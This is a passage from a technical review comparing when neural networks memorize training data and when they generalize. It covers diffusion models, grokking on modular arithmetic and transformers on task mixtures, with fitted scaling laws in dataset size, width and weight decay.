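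Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in transformers, which gives a rough estimate of how much diffusion models can store. At that rate, a network with 4 million parameters could store about 14,000 bits for each of 1,024 faces, more than the 8,192 bits of an uncompressed image. With 32,768 faces, it could store only about 440 bits for each, or 0.4 bits per pixel, so it is plausible that the network reaches its capacity limit between these two dataset sizes. The main CIFAR-10 networks of Favero and colleagues had half a billion parameters. Even with their largest set of 16,384 images, these networks could store about 110,000 bits per image, over four times the uncompressed size, so a lack of capacity is very unlikely to explain the delay they observed.

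A fixed training budget can also make it look as if a network has a capacity threshold. If copying starts after 300 steps per image, a run of two million steps produces copies only for datasets smaller than about 6,700 images, even if the network could eventually store more. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained identical networks with the same budget on 100 to 50,000 images and found such a transition. With 2,000 training images, only 4 of 50,000 generated images were copies. Yet a score the paper computes for each image already distinguished training images from new ones, correctly ranking a random pair of one training image and one new image about 90% of the time. A network may therefore have begun to memorize even when it produces almost no copies.

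### Images, text and a more general argument

Favero and colleagues found the linear law in a wider range of networks. On CIFAR-10, they measured the time at which the losses on training and new images differed by a set amount. They fitted a power law in dataset size to these times, and the exponent was close to 1 for several choices of the amount. When they fitted the law only to sets of up to 2,048 images, it predicted the time for 16,384 images to within 12%. Over that eightfold range, a 12% error in the time corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in the exponent.

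The memorization time also grew linearly when they continued training the image generator Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned images. For text, they trained a network with 165 million parameters to fill in masked characters in 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The fitted exponent was again close to 1, even though this kind of diffusion model hides characters instead of adding Gaussian noise.

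Their theoretical argument covers kernel methods, in which the prediction at one point changes according to the errors at similar points. Very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training behave in this way. To memorize an image, the network must learn a small field of corrections around it, all pointing toward that image. Favero and colleagues call this local pattern a scorelet and estimate how fast it is learned by

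1. averaging the kernel's effect over pairs of points near the image, which gives a factor of 1/n² because each point has a chance of about 1/n of lying near that image
2. dividing by the average squared size of the pattern, which contains a factor of 1/n
3. using the kernel's smoothness at short distances, which adds a factor of σ^ν, since corrections on opposite sides of the image nearly cancel.

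The resulting rate is proportional to σ^ν/n, so the learning time is at least of order n/σ^ν. The exponent ν is 1 for standard networks with ReLU activations and 2 for random features. Memorizing therefore takes longer at low noise, but the time scales linearly with n in both cases.

The calculation gives a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it only sets a lower bound on the time for the slowest of them. It is less informative about when the first copies appear. Still, the measured time grew in proportion to n and to 1/σ in networks with one hidden layer of 8,192 units, including networks whose features could change. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) also traces the two times to a gap in the kernel's eigenvalues. It attributes the gap to training on several noisy versions of each image, which form a tight cluster.

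### Exponents in later tests

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) provide the most useful check in *The two clocks and the innovation window*. They used artificial images so they could tell exactly whether an output was correct, new or copied. Each image had 36 black or white pixels in groups of equal size, and every group had to satisfy a parity rule, such as containing an even number of white pixels. They considered memorization to have started at the step when copies exceeded 10% of the output.

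| Study | Network and data | Dependence of memorization time on n |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Convolutional, faces | Curves coincide when plotted against t/n |
| Favero and colleagues | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Exponent close to 1 |
| Favero and colleagues | Transformer, masked text | Exponent close to 1 |
| Marion and Wu | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Curves coincide when time is divided by n |
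| Wang and colleagues | Diffusion transformer, parity images | Exponent of 1.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | Next-pixel transformer, parity images | Exponent of 0.97 |

The last network predicted pixels one after another, as a language model predicts words, and was not a diffusion model. The linear law still held approximately, but the network's fitted memorization time for 4,096 images was about 6,700 steps, compared with about 460,000 for the diffusion transformer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random noise in diffusion training acts like extra data and slows memorization.

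The exponent of 1.14 does not clearly contradict the studies in which curves coincided after time was divided by n. Over Marion and Wu's range of 2,048 to 16,384 images, a true exponent of 1.14 would leave the rescaled curves misaligned by a factor of only 1.3, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot. Over the 64-fold range in which Bonnaire and colleagues compared losses, the factor would be 1.8. Censoring at the diffusion runs' limit of a million steps is unlikely to have raised the exponent. The fitted law predicts memorization after that limit for sets larger than about 8,000 images. Near the limit, only runs that memorize unusually early produce a measurement, which would make the fitted exponent too low.

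Classification gives a slightly different form. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell with training set size n as a + b/n, where a and b are constants. With a fixed batch size B, the number of steps is therefore (a · n + b)/B, which is a straight line that does not pass through the origin. On a log-log plot, its slope is below 1 for small sets and approaches 1 for large ones, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's power law for storing labels has a slope of 0.7 at every size.

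A single memorization time also doesn't show that networks memorize some examples earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) recorded when each training example first appeared in a network's output and found that typical examples appeared before rare ones, even though every example occurred once in the training set. The networks also reproduced parts of examples before whole examples. If larger datasets contain a different mix of typical and rare examples, the measured exponent could shift for reasons unrelated to n.

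Wang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the rule. Learning it took about 1,000 steps with groups of two pixels, 10,000 with groups of three and 100,000 with groups of four, and these times depended little on n. The memorization time was about the same for every rule. With groups of six, the network memorized before learning the rule if it had 1,024 or 2,048 images, but learned the rule first with 4,096 or more. Favero and colleagues saw a similar boundary with strings from an artificial grammar, whose rules take about 4,096 examples to learn. With fewer examples, the network produced fully grammatical strings only by copying them from the training set.

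### A linear law with a finite threshold

The kinetic account explains the linear law most directly. Each image contributes only 1/n of every training step, while the features common to all images are learned at full speed. This competition is simpler than the one Nguyen and Reddy describe, because the generalizing solution does not need to slow memorization. In the random-feature model, the two sets of directions are learned independently, and memorization comes later only because its eigenvalues are smaller. But learning speed alone does not produce a threshold.

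In the Bayesian account, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, applied to n instead of K, gives a scaling exponent of (p + q)/(1 − α), which equals 1 only if p + q happens to equal 1 − α. The formula is therefore compatible with a linear law but doesn't explain why such different networks would share it. It also has no threshold in either n or K.

The parity experiments also pose a difficulty for this account. With 4,096 images, a next-pixel network that has memorized them needs 12 bits to specify one. A network that has learned only the rule needs 18 bits with groups of two pixels and 30 with groups of six, so the advantage of memorizing rises from 6 bits to 18. If the complexity gap stayed the same, memorization should come three times as early with groups of six as with groups of two when α is 0, and nine times as early when α is 0.5. These factors shrink to about 2 and 3 if the stored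 images of the easier rule also compress better. Wang and colleagues found roughly the same memorization time for every rule, though a twofold difference might not stand out in their data.

The capacity account explains the threshold but not the linear law for training time. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the training loss of a generalizing solution with that of one that stores part of the data, and predicts memorization wherever the second is lower. The network size at which this happens should grow roughly linearly with n, but the comparison does not predict how long the network must train before it memorizes.

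The random-feature model combines the kinetic and capacity accounts in one formula, which gives a linear law when n is far below the threshold and a steeper rise for the slowest directions near it. Marion and Wu think the linear law and early stopping are enough to explain why large diffusion models rarely copy. At 300 steps per image, ten million images would take three billion steps, but that constant comes from one small network, and larger networks memorize sooner. To find the threshold, researchers would need to train a small network on increasingly large sets, for long enough to see whether the local slope rises well above 1 before copying disappears.

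## Crossover in the other direction: grokking on modular arithmetic

The networks described so far generalized first and memorized later, but on small arithmetic problems the order often reverses. Arithmetic modulo a prime p keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 · 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. With p = 113, there are 12,656 division problems. Researchers can train a network on half of them and test it on the rest.

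In one such run in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye's transformer solved 99% of the training problems after about 55 epochs, or passes through the training data, but didn't solve 99% of unseen problems until about epoch 95. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The delay can be far longer. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) recorded delays from 100 to more than 100,000 steps.

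In grokking, the generalizing strategy is the later one. The crossover time runs from the start of training until accuracy on new problems passes a threshold. The delay ends at the same point but starts only once the network has fitted the training problems.

More training data makes the crossover come earlier in grokking, unlike in the earlier sections, where having more tasks or images to memorize delayed it. In grokking, the network has already fitted the training set, and extra problems help it find the rule. When Kataria doubled the share of all problems used for training, the crossover time fell to about a quarter of its previous value.

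Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives a theoretical reason for this in two-layer networks. The output layer first fits the training problems using the hidden layer's random features. The error signal it then passes back makes each hidden unit climb an energy function whose peaks are the features the unit can learn. If the data contain every addition problem modulo an odd number, each peak is a wave of a single frequency over the cycle of remainders, which works for all problems. These peaks remain with somewhat less data, but with too little, the units climb toward features that do not generalize.

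Grokking is hard to explain with the Bayesian account. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the later strategy starts at a disadvantage because it is more complex. But the rule for modular division is much shorter than a list of 6,328 answers, and it fits the training problems just as well. The formula would therefore predict that the network uses the rule from the start, without a delay.

### Timing memorization and generalization separately

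Song and Ye wanted to predict how large a network must be before it groks. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division problems for ten primes between 97 and 139, with ten random seeds for each combination of prime and width. They measured generalization time as the number of epochs until accuracy on new problems reached 99%.

Accuracy on the training problems doesn't show how long memorization takes, because a network that has learned the rule also gets them right. Memorization time was therefore measured on datasets of the same size with random inputs and labels, where there is no rule to learn. It is the number of epochs until training accuracy on these datasets reaches 99%.

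This is an imperfect stand-in because random inputs vary in all four symbols, whereas division problems vary in only two, so the two sets may not be equally hard to store. Song and Ye also scored each batch during training, while dropout was switching off random parts of the network. Scoring after each epoch with dropout off would have made the memorization times 2 to 14 times shorter, with the largest differences in narrow networks.

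The law for memorization depends on f, the information in the labels divided by the network's capacity, which was about 0.785 bits per parameter:

f = n · log₂(p + 2) / (0.785 · P).

The fitted laws, in epochs, are

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^−0.45 · P^−1.11

memorization time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f).

Their R² values, the shares of the variation in log time they explain, are 0.874 and 0.868. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the generalization time by slightly more than half. Doubling p cuts the number of epochs by about a quarter, but each epoch then takes about four times as many steps.

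### Why there are two memorization rates

Song and Ye report a second exponential fit for memorization, 12.07 · e^(11.1 f), with an R² of 0.934. This fit uses all 335 combinations of prime and width in which at least one run finished, with f between 0.02 and 0.51. The fit with a rate of 15.5 uses only the 70 of these combinations with f of at least 0.22, which are the smaller networks.

| f | Epochs to memorize, rate 11.1 | Epochs to memorize, rate 15.5 |
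|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 340 | 310 |
| 0.5 | 3,100 | 6,800 |

A pure exponential would have the same rate in any range, but the two rates differ, so the memorization time seems to rise faster than exponentially. Longer runs support this. At f = 0.49, two networks took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about twice as long as the steeper law predicts and four times as long as the shallower one predicts. At f = 0.56 and 0.60, no network finished within 30,000 epochs, even though the labels should have filled only about 60% of the network's capacity.

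The main runs stopped after 5,000 epochs. In the range used to fit the rate of 15.5, 966 of 1,640 runs were censored, and Song and Ye left them out of the averages. The average times for small networks are therefore too short, but the effect on the fitted rate is hard to predict.

An exponential also has no fixed scaling exponent. At a given network size, the local slope of log time (in epochs) against log n is the rate times f, so it is below 1 at f = 0.05 and between 3 and 5 at f = 0.3.

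One possible explanation is interference between examples. Suppose each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which an update can move the weights. On average, a random update then keeps a share 1 − c/P of its squared length after one example and about e^(−nc/P) after n examples. If learning slows in proportion, the memorization time grows as e^(nc/P), which is exponential in f. With c = p + 1, one less than the number of possible outputs, this gives rates between 11.6 and 15.4 for the ten primes. But Song and Ye chose this value of c after seeing the data. They also need an assumption about noise to explain why the rate fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when each step used the full training set.

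### Where the two times meet

As networks grow, the memorization time falls faster than the generalization time, so the two curves cross. The values below follow from the fitted laws for p = 113.

| Width | Parameters | f | Memorization time (epochs) | Generalization time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 146,000 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 80 | 224,000 | 0.25 | 130 | 110 |
| 96 | 317,000 | 0.17 | 44 | 74 |

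Networks narrower than about 83 should generalize without a delay, because they learn the rule before they can memorize the answers. Wider ones should memorize first and then grok. Nguyen and Reddy describe the same kind of race between in-context learning and memorization, except that here the slower strategy can still take over later.

Song and Ye compared the point where the measured curves cross with the onset of grokking, which they defined as the smallest network size at which all ten runs fitted the training problems before generalizing. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.988. The onset typically came at a parameter count 32% below the prediction.

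The rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A larger prime means a larger training set, so almost any estimate of the required size would rise with p and rank the ten primes nearly correctly.

A more demanding test compares the crossing with capacity alone. At p = 113, a network needs only about 55,000 parameters, or a width of 38, for its capacity to match the information in the labels. When Song and Ye added the crossing to a regression based on this capacity estimate, the regression fit the onsets considerably better. If the crossing carried no extra information, the chance of so large an improvement (the p-value) would be 0.000004. Adding the prime to a regression based on the crossing didn't clearly improve the fit. The test isn't fully independent, because the generalization time and the onset both come from the same accuracy curves.

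They repeated the comparison while varying other settings. Each usable pair in the table is a prime and a setting for which they could locate both the crossing and the onset.

| What varied besides the prime | Usable pairs | Median onset relative to prediction | p-value for adding the crossing to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 32% below | 0.000004 |
| Fraction of problems used for training | 14 of 25 | 43% below | 0.000007 |
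| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 63% below | 0.002 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 26% below | 0.005 |
| Division or addition | 6 of 10 | 58% below | 0.72 |
| Division or multiplication | 6 of 10 | 59% below | 0.67 |

In the last two comparisons, adding the crossing to capacity did not detectably improve the prediction, although a test on six pairs could easily miss a real effect. The gap between predicted and actual onset also varied a lot, so using the crossing to find the network size needed requires calibration for each setting.

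Part of the gap probably arises because division problems follow a rule. At p = 113 and width 64, all ten runs fitted the training problems before they generalized, and generalization takes about 180 epochs by the fitted law. Two networks of the same size needed about 810 epochs on average to memorize random labels. The networks trained on division therefore probably used part of the rule to fit their training problems, so a training accuracy of 99% doesn't show that a network relies on stored answers.

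The delays near the onset are also very short. At width 64, the shortest was three epochs. The crossing thus predicts where a small but consistent delay begins, not how long a network will take to grok.

### A predicted limit at a prime of about 168

The fitted curves cross a second time in very large networks because the memorization time never falls below 2.94 epochs, while the generalization time keeps falling as P grows. Consistent grokking should occur only between the two crossings. This range of sizes narrows as p increases and disappears at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Above that value of p, networks of any size should not grok consistently.

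Song and Ye then trained networks on primes up to 199. The range narrowed, and at 193, 197 and 199 no network they tried had a delay in all ten runs. But five networks at primes beyond the limit did have a delay in every run, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. The apparent disappearance also depends on requiring a delay in all ten runs. At p = 197 and width 316, eight of ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs. When they measured the two times directly, the curves still crossed at all six primes they tested between 173 and 197, although the fitted laws don't cross there.

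The figure of 168 extrapolates in network size as well as in p. The two crossings merge at f = 0.07, far below 0.22, the smallest f in the fitted data. Combining the same generalization law with the other memorization fit, which has a rate of 11.1, would put the limit near 117, which is clearly too low because networks grokked consistently at p = 127 and 139.

The results better fit another prediction, that memorization should outpace generalization more easily on a smaller training set because there is less to memorize. At p = 197, consistent grokking returned when Song and Ye trained on 40% of the problems instead of half, starting at about 760,000 parameters. With 25%, it started at about 107,000.

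### Two very different width exponents

Kataria trained feedforward networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined the two tasks with three widths (128, 256 and 512), four data fractions, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. Each configuration had one run of up to 150,000 steps, and every step used the full training set. The time at which accuracy on new problems passed 95% followed

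t ∝ W^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64,

where D is the fraction of problems used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The R² was 0.73.

This fit uses the 297 runs that grokked and leaves out 59 that finished without grokking and 28 that became unstable. Because the 59 are the slowest runs, the fit probably understates the effect of some settings, above all weight decay. Fewer than 60% of runs grokked at λ = 0.1, but nearly all did at λ = 1 or more. Kataria also fitted a survival model that treats the 59 as censored. Each setting had an effect in the same direction as in the first fit, but the paper does not give the sizes of these effects.

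The data exponent is fairly stable. It was −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stayed between −2.15 and −1.88 when Kataria varied the accuracy threshold from 85% to 99%. It can't be compared with the exponent of −0.45 for p, because a larger prime adds possible answers as well as training problems and leaves the training fraction at one half.

The width exponents are comparable after a conversion. Song and Ye's transformers have

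P = 32W² + (2p + 9)W

parameters, so P grows almost as W², and P^−1.11 becomes roughly W^−2. Doubling the width would then cut the generalization time to about a quarter. In Kataria's networks, it cuts the time by only a sixth. The exponent of −0.27 comes from just three widths and has a standard error of 0.10, but an error of that size cannot explain the difference.

The most likely reason is that the two studies cover different widths. Song and Ye fitted their generalization law only to networks with f of at least 0.22, which corresponds to widths from 20 to about 107. Kataria's narrowest networks had a width of 128. Width had a much weaker effect in Song and Ye's wider networks. In single runs at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, the generalization time scaled as about W^−0.12, though not steadily. The run that generalized at epoch 95 had a width of 128, for which their law predicts about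 40 epochs.

Many of the smaller networks in their fit also generalized without a delay. The exponent of −1.11 therefore describes how quickly small networks learn the rule, whether or not they memorize first, and is not purely a crossover exponent.

The architecture may contribute too. Song and Ye's transformers use normalization, which rescales their internal signals to a standard size. In a simplified network with widths from 128 to 2,048, the magnitude of the width exponent was about 0.27 with full normalization and at most 0.10 without it. Tian's theory suggests that extra width can even hinder feature learning, because the error signal that starts it shrinks roughly as 1/W in wide networks. If so, no single power of W would hold over a large range of widths.

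### Weight norm and weight decay

Other laws tie the delay to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They assume that stored answers need larger weights than the rule does, and that the network groks once weight decay has shrunk the weights enough. In plain gradient descent, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. From this, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) derives a delay proportional to log(R)/(ηλ), where R is the squared norm at memorization divided by the squared norm after grokking. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) adapts the law to AdamW by measuring how fast the norm falls. After calibration on one setting, the adapted law predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 18%. In the same paper, none of six runs grokked when the norm was frozen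 or weight decay was removed after memorization. However, a low norm may not be necessary. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., 2026), networks whose norm was held fixed throughout training could grok above the usual norm, but later. The time to grok grew as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which an unconstrained network groks.

If the delay follows log(R)/(ηλ), it should scale as 1/λ. Measured exponents for the full time to generalize are closer to zero. Verma (2026) found −0.76 in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Kataria found −0.64, and Song and Ye found −0.51. The full time includes the initial memorization, which weight decay doesn't necessarily speed up. Normalization also matters, because it makes a network's output less sensitive to the scale of its weights. In Song and Ye's simplified network, the delay alone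 scaled as λ^−1.04 without normalization and λ^−0.46 with full normalization.

At fixed weight decay and learning rate, width and data can change the delay in the norm-based law only through log(R) or through the speed at which the optimizer shrinks the weights. R ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in the first of these studies, which changes log(R) by a factor of only 1.7, whereas Kataria's law implies an elevenfold difference in time between training on 30% and 97% of the problems. The norm at which networks grok hardly depends on the data, varying by only 1–2% when Truong and colleagues roughly doubled the training fraction. Most of the data effect must therefore come from the speed of shrinking or from something outside the law, such as how quickly the network learns the rule. Kataria found that runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, but that the norm at memorization did not predict when they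 grokked.

Factors other than the amount of data can also change the norm at memorization. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, derived a U-shaped dependence on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and saw this shape when they varied the learning rate with large batches. In full-batch training, a larger training set is also a larger batch, so the change in batch size could explain some of the measured data effect.

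An exponent fitted at one weight decay strength λ may not hold at another. Suppose that memorization takes 500 steps regardless of the data fraction D, and that the delay between memorization and generalization is proportional to 1/(λD²).

| Weight decay λ | Full time at D = 0.3 | Full time at D = 0.6 | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 + 8,000 = 8,500 | 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 500 + 800 = 1,300 | 500 + 200 = 700 | −0.9 |

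Stronger weight decay halves the exponent here, even though the delay follows the same law in both rows. In Kataria's results, the data fraction similarly matters less at stronger weight decay, so the exponent of −2.04 is an average over four strengths. Song and Ye's exponents for p and P come from a single strength, λ = 1.

Weak weight decay causes a different problem, because many runs never grok in the time available. Verma put the boundary at about λ = 0.016 for transformers and 0.051 for feedforward networks. At a weight decay of 0.03, most transformers would grok and most feedforward networks would be censored, so comparing their fitted exponents would mean little.

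## How the crossover moves with network width

Wider networks tend to grok sooner, though the measured width exponents vary considerably. When memorization is the later strategy, all three accounts also predict an earlier crossover in wider networks, so observing this doesn't help choose between them. The accounts differ in how large the change should be and how it depends on the number of tasks, K.

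### Three reasons for an earlier crossover

In the kinetic account, a wider network memorizes faster. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of W hidden units and training changes only the weights in this sum. Each step of gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to its unit's activity, and the change in the output is the sum of the W resulting contributions. At the same learning rate, a network twice as wide corrects its errors about twice as fast, so memorization time is proportional to 1/W for every K.

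In the Bayesian account, complex solutions carry a smaller penalty in a wider network. Wurgaft and colleagues set the penalty for a program of length C at C^β, so a smaller β narrows the gap between the penalties for memorizing and generalizing. The effect is somewhat larger at high K, where the memorizing program is longer.

In the capacity account, a wider network can store more tasks, which raises K_max. This barely changes the crossover time when K is far below K_max, but greatly shortens it when K is close to K_max. In the Markov-chain circuit of Gibson and colleagues, K_max also rose with the size of the task vector.

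The table uses invented values to show what doubling the width once might do. The generalizing program takes 5,000 bits, the memorizing program takes 45 more bits for each task, and α is 0.5. In the capacity row, the assumed time is proportional to (1 − K/K_max)^−2.

| Account | Assumed effect of doubling the width | Crossover earlier at K = 1,000 | Crossover earlier at K = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
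| Kinetic | Memorization twice as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| Bayesian | β falls from 0.30 to 0.25 | 3.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Capacity | K_max rises from 7,000 to 14,000 | 1.2 times | 16 times |

Width studies on transformers usually fix the number of training steps and report the K at which behavior switches, not the crossover time. If the crossover time is proportional to K^a/W^b, the K at the switch grows as W^(b/a). With b = 1 and a = 2, doubling the width multiplies it by only about 1.4.

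### Transformers on task mixtures

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feedforward layers and kept the vectors that pass between layers at 64 entries. In wider networks, the boundary between the strategies moved to larger K, so the networks memorized in more of the runs. The fitted β fell exponentially with width.

That curve is based on three widths, 32, 256 and 512. Accurate values of β at these widths could distinguish an exponential from a power law. With an exponential, log β falls by nearly the same amount from 32 to 256 as from 256 to 512, whereas with a power law the first drop is three times as large as the second. But three points cannot test an exponential that levels off above zero, because that curve also has three parameters.

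Whether β levels off affects how the crossover time scales in wide networks. When β is small, the complexity gap is nearly proportional to it, so if β kept falling exponentially with width, the crossover time would too. Each doubling of the width would then cut the time by a larger factor than the one before, whereas in the kinetic account each doubling halves it.

The fit also has to separate β from γ, the constant that sets how fast evidence builds up. A smaller β or a larger γ gives an earlier crossover, and the two effects differ only modestly across K. They differ more in how gradual the switch is. With the invented program lengths at K = 1,000, the relative distance rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a 2.7-fold increase in training time if β is 0.30, and an 8.3-fold increase if β is 0.25. Changing γ does not affect this ratio. If width lowers the complexity penalty, wider networks should therefore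 switch more gradually on a logarithmic time axis. Wurgaft and colleagues show curves of this kind only for a width of 256.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested five widths, scaling the whole network rather than just the feedforward layers. They trained six-layer transformers for 30,000 steps on Markov chains with six states. Three "major" chains supplied 90% of the sequences, and a pool of "minor" chains supplied the other 10%. They located the pool size at which the network's predictions became closer to those of the generalizing predictor than to those of the memorizing one. The pools differed fourfold in size, so the boundaries below are interpolations.

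| Width | Boundary (minor chains) | Local slope of log boundary against log width |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | – |
| 64 | 84 | 1.4 |
| 128 | 147 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 315 | 1.1 |
| 512 | 388 | 0.3 |

The boundary rose about 12-fold while the number of weights in the layers, which grows as W², rose 256-fold. If storage set the boundary at a fixed number of bits per parameter, the two should have grown in proportion. Even the narrowest network had about 74,000 weights in its layers. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could have stored about 210 bits for every transition probability in the 35 chains at its boundary.

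A second experiment gives more direct evidence against a fixed limit on the number of stored chains. As the pool grows, each minor chain supplies fewer training sequences. At width 128, a network trained on 256 minor chains ended up closer to the generalizing predictor. When Yan and colleagues raised the minor chains' share of the data from 10% to 40%, a network of the same size, trained for the same number of steps on the same number of chains, ended up closer to the memorizing predictor. A fixed limit cannot explain this change, because the network evidently had room for the chains. The kinetic and Bayesian accounts can both explain it, since the larger share supplies more sequences from each chain and also makes the chains more worth memorizing.

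The flattening at the largest width is hard to reconcile with a β that keeps falling exponentially, because that would make the boundary rise ever faster. Raventós and colleagues had seen something similar in regression. Longer embedding vectors, which make the whole network wider, raised the task-diversity threshold of their smaller transformer but not their larger one. They suggested that capacity matters only up to a point.

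### An early result in the opposite direction

The first experiment on how width affects transience seemed to contradict all three accounts. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning on handwritten characters reached a higher peak in wider transformers and then decayed more gradually. They suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. If so, a wider stream would have room for both.

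To check whether width made in-context learning easier, they trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. This supports their explanation, because a network that only got better at memorizing should have lost in-context learning sooner.

The conflict with the three accounts may be smaller than it looks. Recall can't help in the test for in-context learning, so the test doesn't show which strategy dominates when both would work. A wide network might still be able to copy long after it starts relying mostly on recall, and accuracy on the in-weights test did improve with width. The experiment therefore shows that in-context learning lasts longer in wider networks, but not that the crossover comes later. It used two seeds per setting, and nobody has repeated it with the relative distance.

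### Two times that shrink together in diffusion models

Bonnaire and colleagues measured the generalization and memorization times directly in face-generating networks with base widths of 16, 32 and 64. The base width, W, is the number of channels at the finest resolution. Both times were proportional to 1/W. The values below follow from their scaling laws and the constant of 300 steps per image at width 32.

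| Base width | Parameters | Generalization time (steps) | Memorization time per image (steps) | Dataset size where the times meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 188,000 | 600 | 310 |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 300 | 310 |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 150 | 310 |

The last column is constant because the width W cancels. With n training images, the memorization time is about 9,600n/W and the generalization time is about 3,000,000/W, so their ratio is about n/310.

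This is hard to explain by capacity alone. If capacity determined how many images a network could copy by the time it generalized, 16 times as many parameters should have raised that number from about 310 to about 5,000. The smallest network also had enough capacity to store more than 310 faces. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 11,500 bits per face if it stored 310, which is more than an uncompressed image takes up.

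When networks are compared after a fixed number of steps, differences in learning speed alone would again look like a storage limit. After a million steps, the same laws put the boundary between copying and not copying at about 1,700 images for width 16, 3,300 for width 32 and 6,700 for width 64. The growth rate helps distinguish the two explanations, because this boundary is proportional to W, or roughly the square root of the parameter count P, whereas a storage limit should be proportional to P.

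The cancellation holds for networks that still have room to memorize, so it doesn't constrain the capacity threshold, which applies however long a network trains. That threshold may well rise with width, as it does in the random-feature model. If the linear law held throughout, the boundary between copying and not copying would lie at about 940 images after three generalization times and 2,500 after eight, whatever the width. The capacity threshold would stop the boundary from rising in narrow networks first.

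The result also covers only a fourfold range of widths. Over that range, if the true exponent were −0.8 instead of −1, the rescaled curves would be misaligned by a factor of only 1.3. Bonnaire and colleagues say that establishing the full dependence on size would take many more networks. They repeated the experiment with a different kind of network on points from two Gaussian clouds, at widths of 64, 128 and 256. The memorization time was again proportional to 1/W, but the results for the generalization time were inconclusive.

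In other diffusion models, only the memorization time shrinks as width grows. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* compares widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Wider networks memorized much earlier but generalized slightly later, so the period between the two was shorter. The widest network had memorized over 95% of its data points within 4,000 epochs. Under a 1/W law, the narrowest would have reached that level within 64,000 epochs, but it had barely reached 10% after 100,000. The paper describes the narrowest network as having too few parameters for its data, so it may have been close to a storage limit, where the capacity account predicts a much stronger effect of width.

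Greater width can also help or hurt generalization depending on the size of the dataset. In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), wider networks generalized better with 10,000 training samples, but with 3,200 they memorized heavily and generalized badly. This is consistent with both the storage-limit and learning-speed accounts of the boundary, because widening a network can move the boundary above 3,200 samples but keep it below 10,000.

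Marion and Wu compared five convolutional networks of 3 to 201 million parameters, with an approximately eightfold range of widths. Larger networks began to memorize sooner but generated better images before they did. Marion and Wu did not fit an exponent. They argue that the ratio of capacity to dataset size can't explain the pattern, because more data and more parameters have opposite effects on memorization but both improve the best images.

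### Width and learning speed

The kinetic prediction of 1/W assumed the same learning rate at every width. Using the same rate is also the main weakness of the experiments, because it makes a wide network learn everything faster per step, whether or not memorizing has become easier.

How much faster a wider network learns depends on how the researchers scale it. If they divide the output by √W, each weight's gradient shrinks by a factor of √W, and so does the effect of each weight change on the output. The W contributions then add up to the same total at every width, so the speedup disappears. The random-feature model of Bonnaire and colleagues includes this division, which is why its memorization time doesn't depend on W in very wide networks. In their image networks, memorization time scaled as 1/W, as one would expect if width only changed the speed of learning.

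The problem remains with Adam and AdamW because they move each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. W weights that move in a coordinated way therefore still change the output by an amount proportional to W. Researchers can compensate by lowering the learning rate as the width grows, but none of these studies reports doing so.

| Study | What varied | Learning rate |
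|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Feedforward width, 32 to 512 | Constant 0.0005 at every width |
| Yan and colleagues | Width of the whole transformer, 32 to 512 | Peak of 0.0004, no adjustment for width reported |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Base width, 16 to 64 | Constant 0.01 at every width |
| Marion and Wu | 3 to 201 million parameters | Default of 0.0001 |
| Singh and colleagues | Embedding size | Peak of 0.0003, same schedule throughout |

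The separate 1/W laws may partly reflect the choice of learning rate. This objection does not apply to the meeting point of about 310 images, because a change in speed that affects both strategies equally cancels when one time is divided by the other. It also does not explain the gentler decay that Singh and colleagues saw, since faster learning should have made in-context learning fade sooner.

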